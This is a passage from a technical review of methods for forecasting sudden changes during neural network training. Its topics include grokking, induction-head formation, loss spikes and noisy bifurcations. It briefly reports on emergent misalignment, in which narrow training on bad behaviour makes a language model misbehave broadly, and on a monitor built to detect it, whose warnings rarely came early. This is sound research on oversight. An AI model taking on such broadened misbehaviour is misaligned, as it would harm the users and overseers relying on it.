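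| No arc | NC1 changes largely independently of the ratio | A network trained to recognise how far an image is rotated |

A sparse autoencoder represents hidden states using a large dictionary of features, ideally with only a few active at a time. The full V appears there because the language model is frozen, which keeps β_c constant.

According to Yang, the shape depends on whether the ratio starts above or below 1, whether β or β_c changes faster after the crossing, and how quickly the classes separate once they can. The last two become known only during the run, so the classification is better for describing a completed run than for predicting one. The ratio is also a poor measure of how far the classes have separated. In a DINO run on photographs from 100 classes, it peaked at about 1,200 near epoch 35 and fell to about 40 by epoch 300, while NC1 continued to fall.

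### Image models and language models

Yang also tested whether the ratio could reveal a change in training before the results did. The test used DINO, a method that trains a network to match the outputs of a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the network. Yang trained a network with DINO for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, once with normal settings and once with each of several changes. One change removed "sharpening", which makes the teacher's outputs more decisive. Without sharpening, the ratio differed from the normal run's by epoch 2, but the accuracy of the clusters did not differ until epoch 10. Final accuracy was about 25 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the normal run.

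By epoch 2, reducing the batch size from 256 to 32 had also changed the ratio by about the same amount, but final accuracy in that run rose to about 70 per cent. The early change in the ratio therefore indicated that the run was different, but not whether its outcome would be better or worse.

The eight-epoch lead comes from one seed per condition and thresholds Yang chose after seeing the results. Two normal runs with different seeds might also have drifted apart by epoch 2. Yang presents these experiments as a proof of concept and calls for repeated runs before anyone quotes the lead as a detection time.

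In language models, no crossing is observed because a new probe with Yang's usual starting precision starts above the critical value. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the variance in the widest direction is about 380 times the average, and the probe starts about 13 times above the critical value. Small language models trained from scratch show a similar excess before training begins. A much lower starting precision would produce a crossing, but its timing would mostly reflect how quickly the probe adjusts.

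Yang avoids this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the language model's frozen hidden states, because the autoencoder's own precision starts low. Early in the autoencoder's training, its dictionary features begin to separate into more and less interpretable ones. This split happens long after the language model has finished training.

### The grokking test

Grokking gives the clearest test because the change in behaviour is large and comes late in training. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 97, using every training example at every step. Across three seeds, the ratio passed 1 at step 37 on average, the network had memorised its training answers by about step 250, and it generalised near step 8,900.

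The crossing came early partly because of the probe's starting value. In one run, β rose from 0.082 to about 0.20 over the first 100 steps, by which time β_c had fallen to 0.021. If the probe had started at 0.0067 and grown by the same factor, it would have reached only 0.016 by step 100, still below the critical value, and the crossing would have come later in the same network.

Yang then varied the weight decay.

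| Weight decay | Mean steps to generalise | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 864 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 5,008 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 6,064 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 4,250 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 27,091 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 23,618 |
| 0 | None within 50,000 | – |

For weight decay γ above zero, the fitted delay is about

9,050·γ^(−1.23) steps.

The fit is within 6 per cent of the mean at four of the six settings, but 16 per cent too low at 0.7 and 26 per cent too low at 0.2. The crossing stayed at about step 37 throughout.

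The three runs without weight decay crossed just as early, and their ratio eventually exceeded 400, higher than in any run that generalised. None of them had generalised when Yang stopped them after 50,000 steps. They might have done so later, since most runs with a decay of 0.1 or 0.2 generalised only after that point.

A crossing therefore shows at most that a run can generalise, not when it will. Runs that crossed at nearly the same step took between 8,900 and 147,000 steps to generalise, or did not generalise within the time available. An earlier crossing did not mean earlier generalisation either. When Yang trained on half the sums instead of 30 per cent, the ratio passed 1 later, at step 54, but the network generalised much sooner, near step 1,250.

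Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together forecast when a run will generalise. In these experiments, nearly all of the forecast comes from the weight decay, which the experimenter knows before training starts. Forecasting from the weight decay still requires fitting a curve to a set of completed runs.

### Three accounts of the delay

Yang explains the delay as slow growth away from an unstable state. In a simplified model, a small separation between the classes grows at a rate

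μ + c·γ,

where μ is the excess of β over β_c and c measures the contribution of weight decay. The delay is roughly the logarithm of the required growth divided by this rate. If weight decay contributes most of the growth, halving it roughly doubles the delay, which corresponds to an exponent of −1. Yang attributes the steeper −1.23 to corrections that the simple formula leaves out, and treats the exponent as a measurement specific to this task. The model has not been derived from the transformer's own equations, so it remains an analogy between the probe and the network.

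Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is stuck in a metastable state until noise carries it over a barrier. For batch size B and learning rate η, they predict an average wait τ of

log τ = log τ₀ + c·B/η,

where τ₀ is a basic timescale and c is proportional to the height of the barrier. The wait is extremely sensitive to the noise. If τ₀ is 10 steps and the wait is 1,000 steps, doubling the batch size makes it 100,000.

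One test used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From a random start, the network learned both in about 10 epochs. When it started with only one feature learned, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. When it started with neither, it went through two successive waits that together lasted more than 10,000 epochs.

When they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the wait lay close to the predicted straight line. However, a lower learning rate also slows everything else in training. Changing only the batch size would isolate the noise better, but they kept it at 64. The barrier they inferred was about fifty times higher than the lowest barrier between the two states. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

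In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network on just 25 examples. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, and then the gap closed abruptly, as in grokking, although this network could not memorise its examples. They have shown that a trapped network can produce a grokking-like curve, but not that networks trained from an ordinary random start get trapped. In their main experiment, a random start avoided the trap.

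Song and Ye explain whether there is a delay at all, through their race between memorising and generalising. They found that memorisation time is approximately

12·exp(11f) epochs,

where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training answers would fill if they followed no rule. At f = 0.1 this is about 37 epochs, and at f = 0.4 about 1,000. A larger network has a smaller f and so memorises faster. Its generalisation time also falls, but less steeply at first. Small networks therefore generalise without a delay, and grokking begins at the size where memorisation becomes faster.

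Across ten moduli, the size at which the two measured times became equal gave almost the same ranking as the size at which consistent grokking began. It was typically about 48 per cent too large, however. This test is less independent than a forecast, because the generalisation times and the observed delays came from the same runs. The evidence was also weaker when weight decay varied. Both the predicted and the observed onset could be located in only 19 of 42 cases, and the prediction added nothing detectable beyond the modulus and the weight decay.

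### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two measured exponents for weight decay appear to disagree. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo 113 and found that generalisation time was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.512, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.559 to −0.472. By this estimate, reducing weight decay tenfold would make generalisation take about 3.3 times as long, whereas Yang's exponent gives a factor of 17.

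But the experiments differed in the task, the number of layers, the share of data used for training and the batch size. Yang's formula can also give a shallower slope, with an exponent of about −0.5 if μ and c·γ are equal. Song and Ye's theoretical models do not fully reproduce their measured times. Comparing the two exponents would be informative only if someone measured both in the same set-up.

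Other observations distinguish the accounts more clearly.

| Observation | Slow growth | Noise-driven escape | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches at the same learning rate | Little change in the number of steps | A much longer delay | Depends on how each of the two times changes |
| Stronger weight decay | A shorter delay | A longer delay in the linear model | Faster generalisation, as measured |
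| Copies forked halfway through the plateau | About half the original wait remains | The full average wait remains | About half the original wait remains |
| A much smaller network | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | The delay disappears once memorisation is slower |

The prediction about weight decay follows from how the barrier arises in a linear network. In the earlier one-weight example with loss (1 − w³)²/4 + β·w², where β is the penalty, the solution at w = 0 is stable only because of the penalty. For small β, the barrier around it is about 0.6·β³, so doubling the penalty makes it eight times as high. However, Yang and Song and Ye both found that stronger weight decay shortens the wait in modular arithmetic. A barrier around a memorising solution could behave differently, because memorised answers need large weights, which the penalty discourages.

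Yang's experiments also provide evidence against noise-driven escape in modular addition. They used every training example at every step, so the gradient had no batch noise. Without noise, the predicted wait for escape is infinite, but the networks still generalised.

The spread of the waiting times also fits slow growth better than a sudden escape over a barrier. When the barrier is high, a run that has already waited 5,000 steps is no closer to escaping than when it started, so the standard deviation of the waits is about equal to their mean. In Yang's sweep, it was 10 to 31 per cent of the mean across the six settings. These estimates are rough because each setting had only three seeds, but all are well below 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' finding that the rotation mechanism forms gradually during the plateau is also more consistent with slow growth.

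None of this rules out noise-driven escape in other tasks. The race explanation could also be correct alongside either slow growth or noise-driven escape. Those two explain why generalisation takes so long, and the race determines whether memorisation finishes first, which makes the delay visible.

### Losses that move together

The precision ratio depends on how widely the hidden states spread. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, instead look for examples whose losses rise and fall together. They reason that a new skill affects many examples at once. When training begins to move the weights in a direction relevant to that skill, the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together, possibly before the average loss has fallen noticeably.

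The method starts with a fixed set of examples, called the probe set. At regular intervals during training, the researcher records the loss on each one and keeps the most recent measurements in a sliding window. The covariance of examples i and j is

C_ij = ⟨ℓ_i·ℓ_j⟩ − ⟨ℓ_i⟩⟨ℓ_j⟩,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and the brackets mean an average over the window. These numbers form a matrix, which Hennick and Corlouer call the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix. The warning signal is the variance of its eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity.

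Take four examples. If their losses fluctuate independently and by the same amount, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their variance is 0. If the losses mostly move together, the eigenvalues might be 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is still 1, but the variance is

(2.4² + 3 × 0.8²)/4 = 1.92.

A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates the number of independent patterns of movement. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It falls from 4 in the first case to about 1.4 in the second. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue shows which examples are moving together, so a researcher can check whether they depend on a common skill.

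This takes little compute because it requires only the losses on the probe set and no Hessian. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the eigenvalue variance gives early warning of continuous transitions through critical slowing down. They tested the method on deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking, and emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. In all four settings, researchers already knew that a transition occurs and roughly what it looks like.

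The signal can also rise for other reasons. A higher learning rate could double the size of every fluctuation without any new coordination. Each eigenvalue would then be four times as large, and the variance in the example would rise from 1.92 to about 31. The participation ratio would stay the same, so it can help identify this case. A steady fall in all the losses is harder to rule out, because within a short window it also looks like coordinated movement. The signal then reflects a change already visible in the average loss.

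Short windows cause another problem because they make the eigenvalues unequal even if all the losses fluctuate independently. For example, twenty measurements of 100 examples give at most 19 eigenvalues above zero. Researchers therefore need to compare the signal with its usual level in the same set-up rather than with zero.

The hardest problem is choosing the probe set, because the covariance can reveal a new skill only if the set contains examples that depend on it. In modular addition, almost any random sample works because every example uses the same rule. But if a new behaviour affects 1 per cent of possible inputs, a random set of 100 has only about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least two affected examples, the minimum needed to measure whether they change together. A larger set helps, but the affected examples still have to stand out from everything else the model is learning.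 For a rare behaviour, a researcher would need to choose suitable examples in advance, which requires some idea of what the behaviour will be.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, return to the covariance of the hidden states but use all of its eigenvalues. They divide each eigenvalue by the total to get a share p_k, and compute

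H = −Σ_k p_k·log p_k / log d,

where d is the number of eigenvalues. H is 1 when the hidden states vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary in only one. The eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 1, while 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.42. Doubling every hidden state would divide Yang's critical precision by four but leave H unchanged.

In one-layer transformers learning modular arithmetic, H fell below about 0.609 before generalisation in all ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps earlier. This is much closer to the visible change than Yang's crossing. Truong and colleagues also mixed the hidden states during training to keep H from falling, and generalisation came about 5,000 steps later on average. This delay suggests that the link between H and generalisation is more than a coincidence in timing, although mixing could also interfere with the network's computation in other ways.

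The threshold comes from the same kind of runs it describes. A task on combining permutations had a different threshold, 0.655. Simple feed-forward networks showed the same fall in entropy without grokking, so a warning rule based on the transformers would have given false alarms for those networks.

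## How accurate are forecasts when they are scored in advance?

A threshold chosen from completed runs, like the one Truong and colleagues used for spectral entropy, can appear predictive and still fail on the next run. A fair test fixes the warning rule first, then applies it to new runs.

### What a scored forecast needs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out a protocol for scoring forecasts of when an ability appears during training. The definition of the event must not depend on how the run turns out. Howe at first dated the event to when a run reached half its maximum score, but in one run a late outlier raised the maximum and shifted the date. A fixed threshold avoids this problem. The forecasting rule can raise one alarm per run, using only the measurements available by then. The lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm, and an alarm after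 the event scores zero.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the event never happens. A run that stopped early is a poor choice, because an alarm might have proved correct if training had continued. Howe therefore trained "blocked" runs, in which the ability cannot form because the data lacks the relevant pattern or the network lacks a layer the ability needs.

A forecast date also needs an interval, and a 90 per cent interval should contain the event in about nine out of ten new runs. Forecasters must fix all of these choices before the test runs exist. Howe committed each rule to a public repository before training the runs that would test it.

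Scores that ignore timing can be badly misleading. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for monitors that read a language model's activity while it writes. They studied endless repetition, a failure that always continues to the length limit. A rule that fires only on the last permitted token therefore gets an almost perfect AUC, although it gives no advance warning. They also compare each monitor with alarms fired at random, because even a random alarm will precede the failure if the failure comes late enough.

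### High scores with little warning

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested a grokking signal on new seeds. They recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers, fitted a linear rule to how those probabilities changed over a short window, and used the size of the fitting error as the signal. The signal had an AUC of 0.93, but the alarm rule they had fixed beforehand fired in six of the twelve runs that did not grok, as well as in four of the five that did. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from 142 to 2,426. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the runs that grokked.

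*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports much longer lead times. Xu applies the gradient steps from two batches of examples in both orders and measures how far apart the weights end up. On two sequence tasks, this difference rose before the network generalised in nearly every run, sometimes with more than 95 per cent of the wait left.

These early alarms are little help in predicting when a network will generalise. On a task of tracking how deeply brackets were nested, three seeds with a learning rate of 0.001 all triggered the alarm at step 200 but generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the seed with the earliest alarm generalised last. Xu fits a close power law between the lead and the time to generalise, but when alarms come very early, the lead is nearly all of that time, so the two are bound to be related.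 False alarms are also a concern, because Xu's modular arithmetic runs that never grokked still showed 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature. The alarm requires a tenfold rise in the signal and an absolute value of at least 20.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses hidden states to detect emergent misalignment in language models. The monitor takes little compute and is accurate, wrongly flagging 2 per cent of safe checkpoints and missing 2 per cent of dangerous ones. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four, so its median lead was zero.

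### Forecasting induction heads

Howe's main result is a forecast of when induction heads begin to copy repeated text. It uses as a precursor the formation of the previous-token head, which works with them from an earlier layer.

The experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. In the artificial training text, each token depended on the one before it, and passages repeated at varying distances so that the networks could not copy by position alone. The event to be predicted was an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two successive evaluations. A 2-nat advantage means giving the right token roughly seven times as much probability. The alarm fired when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

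The events occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Alarm times and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the alarms came a median of 975 steps before the events. A threshold on the training loss, which Howe chose with hindsight to perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs well because it detected the drop while it was happening. The slight improvement in copying before each event was unrelated to when the event occurred.

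A forecast made before training cannot distinguish between these runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads appear after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62) updates,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens this gives about 2,800 updates. The formula works well across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, but it gives every run with the same settings the same date.

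Howe's alarm helps predict when the event will occur in an individual run. The lead times in 15 of the runs gave an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell within that interval in all of the other 15 runs. The interval is 300 steps wide, whereas the events were spread over 1,750 steps.

None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. Ten of them used the same language without repeated passages, and their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061. The other five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head.

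### Blind tests and a trap

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new configurations. The interval contained the event in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in nine of ten runs with a new language of the same type. Every alarm came before the event, and the three blocked runs that accompanied each test produced no false alarms.

The absence of false alarms on blocked runs was partly due to the choice of language. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in the original language the head was useful only for copying. Howe then built a language where the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so the head was useful whether or not the network could learn to copy. In this language, the simple rule gave false alarms in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

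The repaired rule also requires an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation as a high previous-token score. Howe specified the rule before these runs. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, or in the ten without repetition from the original language. In ten runs where the induction head formed, the alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal alone would not have been enough, because it briefly gave false alarms in two of ten runs.

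Tests in the original language alone would have shown no false alarms, even though the rule fails completely in the other language. Blocked runs are informative only if they cover the other reasons a precursor might appear.

### A fraction of the time to the event

The 975-step lead between alarm and event did not stay fixed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84.3 per cent and a full range of 74 to 90 per cent. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm.

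If a lower learning rate slowed every part of training equally, it would delay the alarm and the event by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged, which would explain part of this stability. It would not explain why the fraction is near 84 per cent, or why it is similar in different languages. Howe suggests competition between the things a network could learn, but only as a hypothesis.

Howe found the fraction after seeing the 80 runs, then froze an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate. It contained all five events, but with so few events the true coverage could still be about 55 per cent. The interval is also more than four times as wide as the fixed interval, since an alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast between steps 6,105 and 7,480. For an already calibrated configuration, this is only a little narrower than the range of the events.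 Its advantage is that it can be used at an untried training speed.

### What failed in the grokking runs

Howe developed the protocol on 466 grokking runs, which included transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning handwritten digits. Some runs used ordinary training, while in others Howe added a training term that pulled related hidden states together, or held the overall size of the weights fixed. These changes could shift the time of generalisation by a factor of up to 100. In Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), giving a network only the information that a + b and b + a belong together, while controlling the size of its weights, brought generalisation forward 17-fold.

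On new seeds with familiar kinds of training, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones, it stopped giving useful warnings. It had relied partly on the size of the weights to avoid false alarms, and the alterations had changed that size. A simpler probe of the hidden states kept its lead but gave false alarms on runs that only looked similar.

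Combining the simple probe with a range of weight sizes known from earlier experiments restored a lead of 12,400 steps with no misses. Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

Every forecaster that Howe tried failed on another set of arithmetic runs. Some of these runs had learned the relevant internal structure but could not generalise. They showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did before generalising, so no threshold could detect the successful runs while keeping false alarms to 5 per cent.

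The most striking failure was a spectral probe that needed no labels. It had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but then gave false alarms on new blocked runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly detected the experimental alterations rather than the approach of generalisation. Hennick and Corlouer used a different method, but this failure is a good reason to test theirs in the same way.

### What public checkpoints can test

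Howe also looked for this sequence in language models that other groups had trained. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, but the advantage on repeated text was only 0.02 nats. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, that advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

In both generations of OLMo, another family of open models, the previous-token head again formed before the copying ability. After 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo had a clear previous-token head but an advantage of only 0.71 nats, and it passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had thought that OLMo's earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, was probably too late to show the change. OLMo-2 had the head but no copying ability after 1 billion tokens, and it had both at its next available checkpoint, at 21 billion.

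This is good evidence that the precursor comes first in real language models, but it cannot test forecasts for individual runs because Howe had only one run of each configuration. All five Pythia models jumped between the same two checkpoints, so there were no differences in timing to predict. A formula based on batch and context size would have predicted the timing just as well.

Pythia has runs with several seeds, but their checkpoints are far apart. They are available at step 512, step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that, so the whole induction transition falls between two consecutive checkpoints. The same checkpoints could support a real test of forecasts for abilities that appear later and vary more between seeds.

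### Why identical settings give different dates

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They gave each model a short prompt and found the first checkpoint at which its most likely next token was correct. On a task that required repeating a string of numbers, models of the same size trained from different seeds succeeded at widely different times, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights.

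The researchers then took a model from just before it acquired an ability and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

Small artificial tasks show why that can take so long. In one task, each output depended on whether a particular subset of the 16 input bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned the outputs in sudden steps, and networks with different seeds learned them in different orders. The hardest outputs to learn depended on about half the bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. With 8 bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000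 steps.

A search like this can look random from outside even though each run follows definite update rules. Howe's precursor helps because it shows that one part of the search has succeeded. Before the previous-token head forms, a forecast based on the known settings is the same for every seed.

### Warnings of loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Spikes are easy to date and happen often enough to score many warnings, though they need not involve a new strategy. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained transformers on modular addition. They chose warning thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on 16 others, which contained 23 spikes. A warning counted as correct if it came in the 500 steps before a spike.

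| Warning based on | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive fluctuations in the size of the weights | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the loss curve | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Estimated dimension of the loss dynamics | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Largest recent weight update | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Largest attention score | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

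The paper's own method, the dimension estimate, did no better than the lowest recent loss. Roughness is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss, divided by the standard deviation of log loss. For a stationary series with lag-one autocorrelation ρ, it equals √(2(1 − ρ)), so low roughness is the same as high autocorrelation. High autocorrelation is the classic signal of critical slowing down, so that signal worked here. But a steady downward trend in the loss also lowers roughness, so the result does not show that a solution was losing stability.

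A false-alarm rate that looks small can still mean one false alarm for every spike caught. The published rates differ in steps of about 0.106 per 10,000 updates, which corresponds to one alarm in roughly 94,000 scored updates. A rate of 2.44 therefore means 23 false alarms, which matches the number of spikes caught.

Warnings are harder to find in large training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports that gradient size helped little in predicting a spike after accounting for how recently and how often the run had already spiked. The gradient rose very close to the onset, but that rise could be part of the spike.

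Knowing what causes a loss spike may help to forecast it. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026) studied spikes that end a run after long, apparently healthy training. Rounding errors in the output layer grew rapidly before the spikes. Lower numerical precision made the spikes come sooner, and higher precision made training more stable, so the errors appear to be part of the cause. An alarm based on these errors would still need its false-alarm rate measured on runs that stay healthy.

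General skill at forecasting training curves has not been enough to predict a run's outcome. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs, and also gave language models the settings and code. The best language model's error on smooth loss curves was 66 per cent lower than the error from repeating the last value, but no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

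### How often a warning would be right

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, using the repaired rule for the language where the simple one failed. If the true false-alarm rate were 8.7 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 33 runs would be 5 per cent, or (1 − 0.087)³³, so a true rate near 9 per cent is still plausible. Applying this estimate to future runs assumes that they will resemble the blocked ones.

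The false-alarm rate matters more when events are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 windows of training and 1 per cent of them precede an event. If it detects 90 per cent of those, it gives 90 correct warnings. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it also gives 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent.

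These rates are per window, while Howe's are per run. At 5 per cent per window, a run with 100 independent windows would have a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Mechanisms instead of bifurcation formulas

The best forecasts of new abilities so far rest on a known mechanism. Howe could choose the previous-token head because earlier research had shown that induction heads depend on it. The alarm threshold, the 975-step lead and the 84 per cent fraction all came from measurements of training runs, and none required a critical temperature or an eigenvalue that reaches zero. There may have been no critical point to calculate, since the useful attention grew steadily from the start in the closely related transformer that Gibson and colleagues studied.

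This limits where the method applies. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models usually have a single run and no blocked versions of it. Blocked versions can in principle be made at any size, but making them requires knowing which data or which part of the network the ability depends on.

Howe's forecasts also concern when an ability appears, not which of several strategies a network will adopt. All the successful runs formed induction heads. An ability can also appear without the network committing to it. In the smallest Pythia model Howe examined, the induction score reached 0.93 and then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

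## What decides which strategy wins, and can a push change it?

In the pitchforks described so far, the two new solutions were equally good and chance decided between them. Competing strategies in a network are rarely evenly matched. The training data may support one slightly better, or the starting weights may lie slightly closer to it. The simplest model of this imbalance adds a small constant push to the pitchfork.

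### A split with a small bias

Suppose a single weight w follows

dw/dt = k·w − w³ + h,

where k is the control parameter and h is the bias. This is downhill motion on the tilted loss from earlier, whose lowest point slides smoothly to the positive side and never loses stability. Take h = 0.001. At k = −0.1 the weight rests at about 0.01, where the pull back towards zero balances the bias. At k = 0 that pull has gone and only the w³ term opposes the bias, so the weight rests at the cube root of h, which is 0.1. The same small bias now moves the weight ten times as far.

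The rival branch, on the negative side, does not exist until k exceeds

3·(h/2)^(2/3) ≈ 0.019.

*Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions* (Nené, Rivington and Zaikin, 2018) uses this formula to study how cells choose between fates. The rival branch appears in a fold at w ≈ −0.08, separated from the favoured branch by a barrier that grows quickly. By k = 0.1, random noise of size 0.01 would need roughly 10²⁰ steps on average to carry a weight from the rival branch back to the favoured one.

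### The odds of each branch

Without noise, a weight that starts at rest with k well below zero always ends on the favoured branch. To see what noise does, let k rise at a steady rate, k = r·t, so that t = 0 is the moment when the unbiased system would cross. While w is small, the w³ term hardly matters. Any displacement then shrinks until t = 0 and grows afterwards. A push at time u ends up multiplied by

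exp(r·t²/2) · exp(−r·u²/2)

at a later time t. The first factor is the same for every push, so only the second determines how much each one counts.

Adding up the bias with these weights gives a total of h·√(2π/r). The noise adds up to a random total with standard deviation s·(π/r)^(1/4), where s is the size of the noise. The favoured branch wins if the sum of the two is positive, which has probability

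Φ(1.88·h / (s·r^(1/4))).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For h = 0.001 and s = 0.01, the favoured branch wins 97 per cent of the time at r = 0.0001 and 72 per cent at r = 0.01.

Ramp speed has a weak effect because it enters only as a fourth root. Slowing the ramp a hundredfold improves the odds about as much as tripling the bias or cutting the noise to a third.

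Timing matters much more, because the factor exp(−r·u²/2) is a bell curve centred on the crossing. The steering window extends 1/√r steps on either side. An earlier push fades before the crossing, and a later one has to overcome a displacement that has already grown. At r = 0.0001, the window extends 100 steps each way. With a bias that acts only within those 200 steps, the favoured branch still wins about 90 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent if the bias is permanent. If the same bias stops 200 steps before the crossing, the favoured branch wins 52 per cent of runs, however long the bias lasted. Because of the delay after a crossing, the window has usually closed by the time anyone can see which branch the system is on.

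The calculation ignores the w³ term. This is safe only if s is much smaller than √r, the condition *Stochastic calculus* gives for separating the noisy early part of a path from the later part. In the 97 per cent example, s and √r are both 0.01, so that figure is rough. Dividing h and s by ten makes the approximation reliable without changing the predicted percentages.

### Checks on circuits and simulations

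Physicists tested this theory on electronic circuits in the 1980s. In *Observation of symmetry breaking, state selection and sensitivity* (1986), Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock swept a noisy circuit through a bifurcation under a small bias and found good agreement with the theory. In *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise* (1986), Hanggi, Moss and McClintock used a linear ramp like the one above and measured the probability of each branch. They compared their results with a theory that had also been applied to the origin of life, to address why living things use molecules of only one handedness.

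The formula and these two experiments treat successive disturbances as independent, but disturbances in training may not be. In *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise* (Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock, 1986), the same team used noise correlated over time and found that the correlation time had little influence on the outcome. This makes sense if the correlation time is much shorter than the steering window, since the system adds up the noise across the whole window.

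For h = 0.05, s = 0.1 and r = 1, the formula predicts that 83 per cent of runs will end on the favoured branch. In simulations by Nené and colleagues, roughly 80 per cent did. These runs first drove the system back through the critical region to remove the effect of its starting state. The share fell to about 60 per cent when the noise included occasional very large jumps, so the formula is more accurate for correlated noise than for noise with extreme values.

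All of these systems had known equations. For a network, someone would have to estimate the bias, the noise and the ramp speed along the one direction in which the strategies separate.

### When the starting state is already unstable

Many plateaus in training lie near saddles that were unstable from the first step. In that case k is positive and constant, and a push u steps after the start counts in proportion to exp(−k·u). The probability of ending on the positive side becomes

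Φ((w₀ + h/k)·√(2k)/s),

where w₀ is the starting weight. With k = 0.1, h = 0 and s = 0.01, this gives 52 per cent from w₀ = 0.001 and 99 per cent from w₀ = 0.05, the same as the shares in the one-weight fork test.

The steering window now opens at the first step and closes after about 1/k steps, so pushes lose influence from the start.

The formula also explains why different seeds can disagree even when forks of a single run all agree. A bias from the training data is the same in every run, but w₀ differs between seeds. If w₀ is large compared with the noise, the starting weights determine which solution each run reaches, and even forks made at the first step of a run will reach the same one.

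### Disturbances at different times

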